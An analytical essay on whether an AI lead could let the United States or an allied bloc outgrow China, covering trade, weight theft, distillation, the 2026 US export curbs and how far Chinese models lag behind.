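In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks what it would take for one country to outgrow all the others combined. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy pulls ahead, but countries that trade with one another can grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To be sure of pulling ahead, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output.

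AI might raise the American share that far. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, America's share would rise from 25 to 73 per cent. The share itself could not rise eightfold, because that would take it to 200 per cent. The comparison only illustrates what is possible, because Britain had much longer to build its lead.

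The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow the rest without such a rise. But output overstates what they could contribute to a physical takeoff, since it includes health care, housing and banking. China would compare much better on steel, magnets or new power stations.

Davidson also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. If trade suddenly ended, every country would lose access to some essential goods, including advanced chips. He suggests that output might fall to a third of its former level everywhere, which would leave America's share of world output unchanged. But the fall might be uneven. If the United States started with 55 per cent of world output, and its output fell to a third while everyone else's fell to half, its share would drop to 45 per cent. The United States imports about half of its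 machine tools and most types of robot, so its industry could well suffer more than China's.

Davidson thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually. It could replace one import at a time, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms. A gradual reduction would give the leader time to build the factories it lacked, but its rivals could use the same time to improve their AI.

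An alliance might also have trouble staying together. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could prevent this. Still, the United States would need Japanese and German machine tools, and both countries might want guarantees, such as continued access to American AI, before they helped it pull ahead.

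### Can a country with factories get the AI it needs?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model in another country the same day, whereas a factory takes months or years to reproduce. A country with many factories could therefore gain from AI that it didn't develop. It could rent access to a foreign model, steal the weights or use an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download it. It could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation.

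A stolen model is less useful without enough computing power. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model called Agent-2, but China's DeepCent still progresses only half as fast as America's OpenBrain. China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and American companies have 70 per cent. In August 2027 China is two months behind, and its AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for America's. China then loses its last spy and has to develop later models on its own.

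Suppliers can withdraw rented AI much faster than they can take away a factory. An American company could close its foreign customers' accounts at once, and robots that depended on its data centres would lose the AI controlling them. The robots might still be able to do some work. *AI 2027* imagines robots with a small onboard model that can handle most simple jobs without an internet connection. A factory owner could also keep a downloaded model on its own computers, but would still need more chips to expand.

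The countries with factories can withhold their products too. If the United States and China stopped trading completely, China would have to use its own AI, which might be several months behind, and the United States would have to replace Chinese magnets, which SemiAnalysis estimates could take five to ten years. If AI progressed at an ordinary rate, the United States would lose more. In a very fast software loop, a lead of several months could be worth more than a supply of magnets, if the better AI could design motors that didn't need them and American factories could make those motors in time.

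### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind the best American ones, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap in test results was 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 per cent by October. These percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in test scores can separate a model that finishes a long job from one that gets stuck.

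In July, Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that the new model from the Beijing company Moonshot could narrow the American lead to weeks. The outlook changed in November, when the US government introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic also strengthened their defences against distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* explains that Chinese developers had long relied on both overseas data centres and distillation.

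The first effects are delays. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These details come from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If it loses overseas computing entirely, it expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

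If a company releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. If it releases one every year, the average is six months. Moving to yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, and up to six just before a release, if each new model were as close to the best American ones on release as before. This roughly fits Ahmed's (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The lag could grow further if a chip shortage also made each new model weaker, but it could shrink again if China made more good chips of its own.

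Even a nine-month lead in AI would not offset China's lead in factories if American industry took a year to double. American industry would grow 1.7-fold in nine months, less than half the fourfold growth it would need to match China's lead in machine tools. The rule could have a larger effect if it kept China's best AI years behind, or if the software loop made each month of delay matter much more.

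### Which conditions favour which side?

The value of a lead in AI depends on how quickly industry can double. If it doubled every year, a two-year lead would allow fourfold growth, about enough to match China's lead in machine tools. Trade lets the AI leader buy machines, but it also lets countries with factories rent the leader's AI and build most of the robots themselves.

| Condition | Favours the AI leader | Favours the country with more factories | Position in late 2026 |
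|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the AI lead | Two years or more, or about six months in a very fast software loop | Less than a year, with ordinary progress in AI | About four months, perhaps rising to nine |
| Industrial doubling time | Three months or less | One year or more | About eight years for the world's stock of industrial robots |
| Openness of trade | The leader can import machines, parts and materials but limit sales of its AI | Companies sell AI freely abroad, or trade stops and the leader loses its suppliers | Mostly open, with growing restrictions on chips and rare earths |
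| Access to AI | The leader can withhold its best models and the chips to run them | Others can rent, copy or develop models that are nearly as good | Tighter since November, but good Chinese models are free to download |
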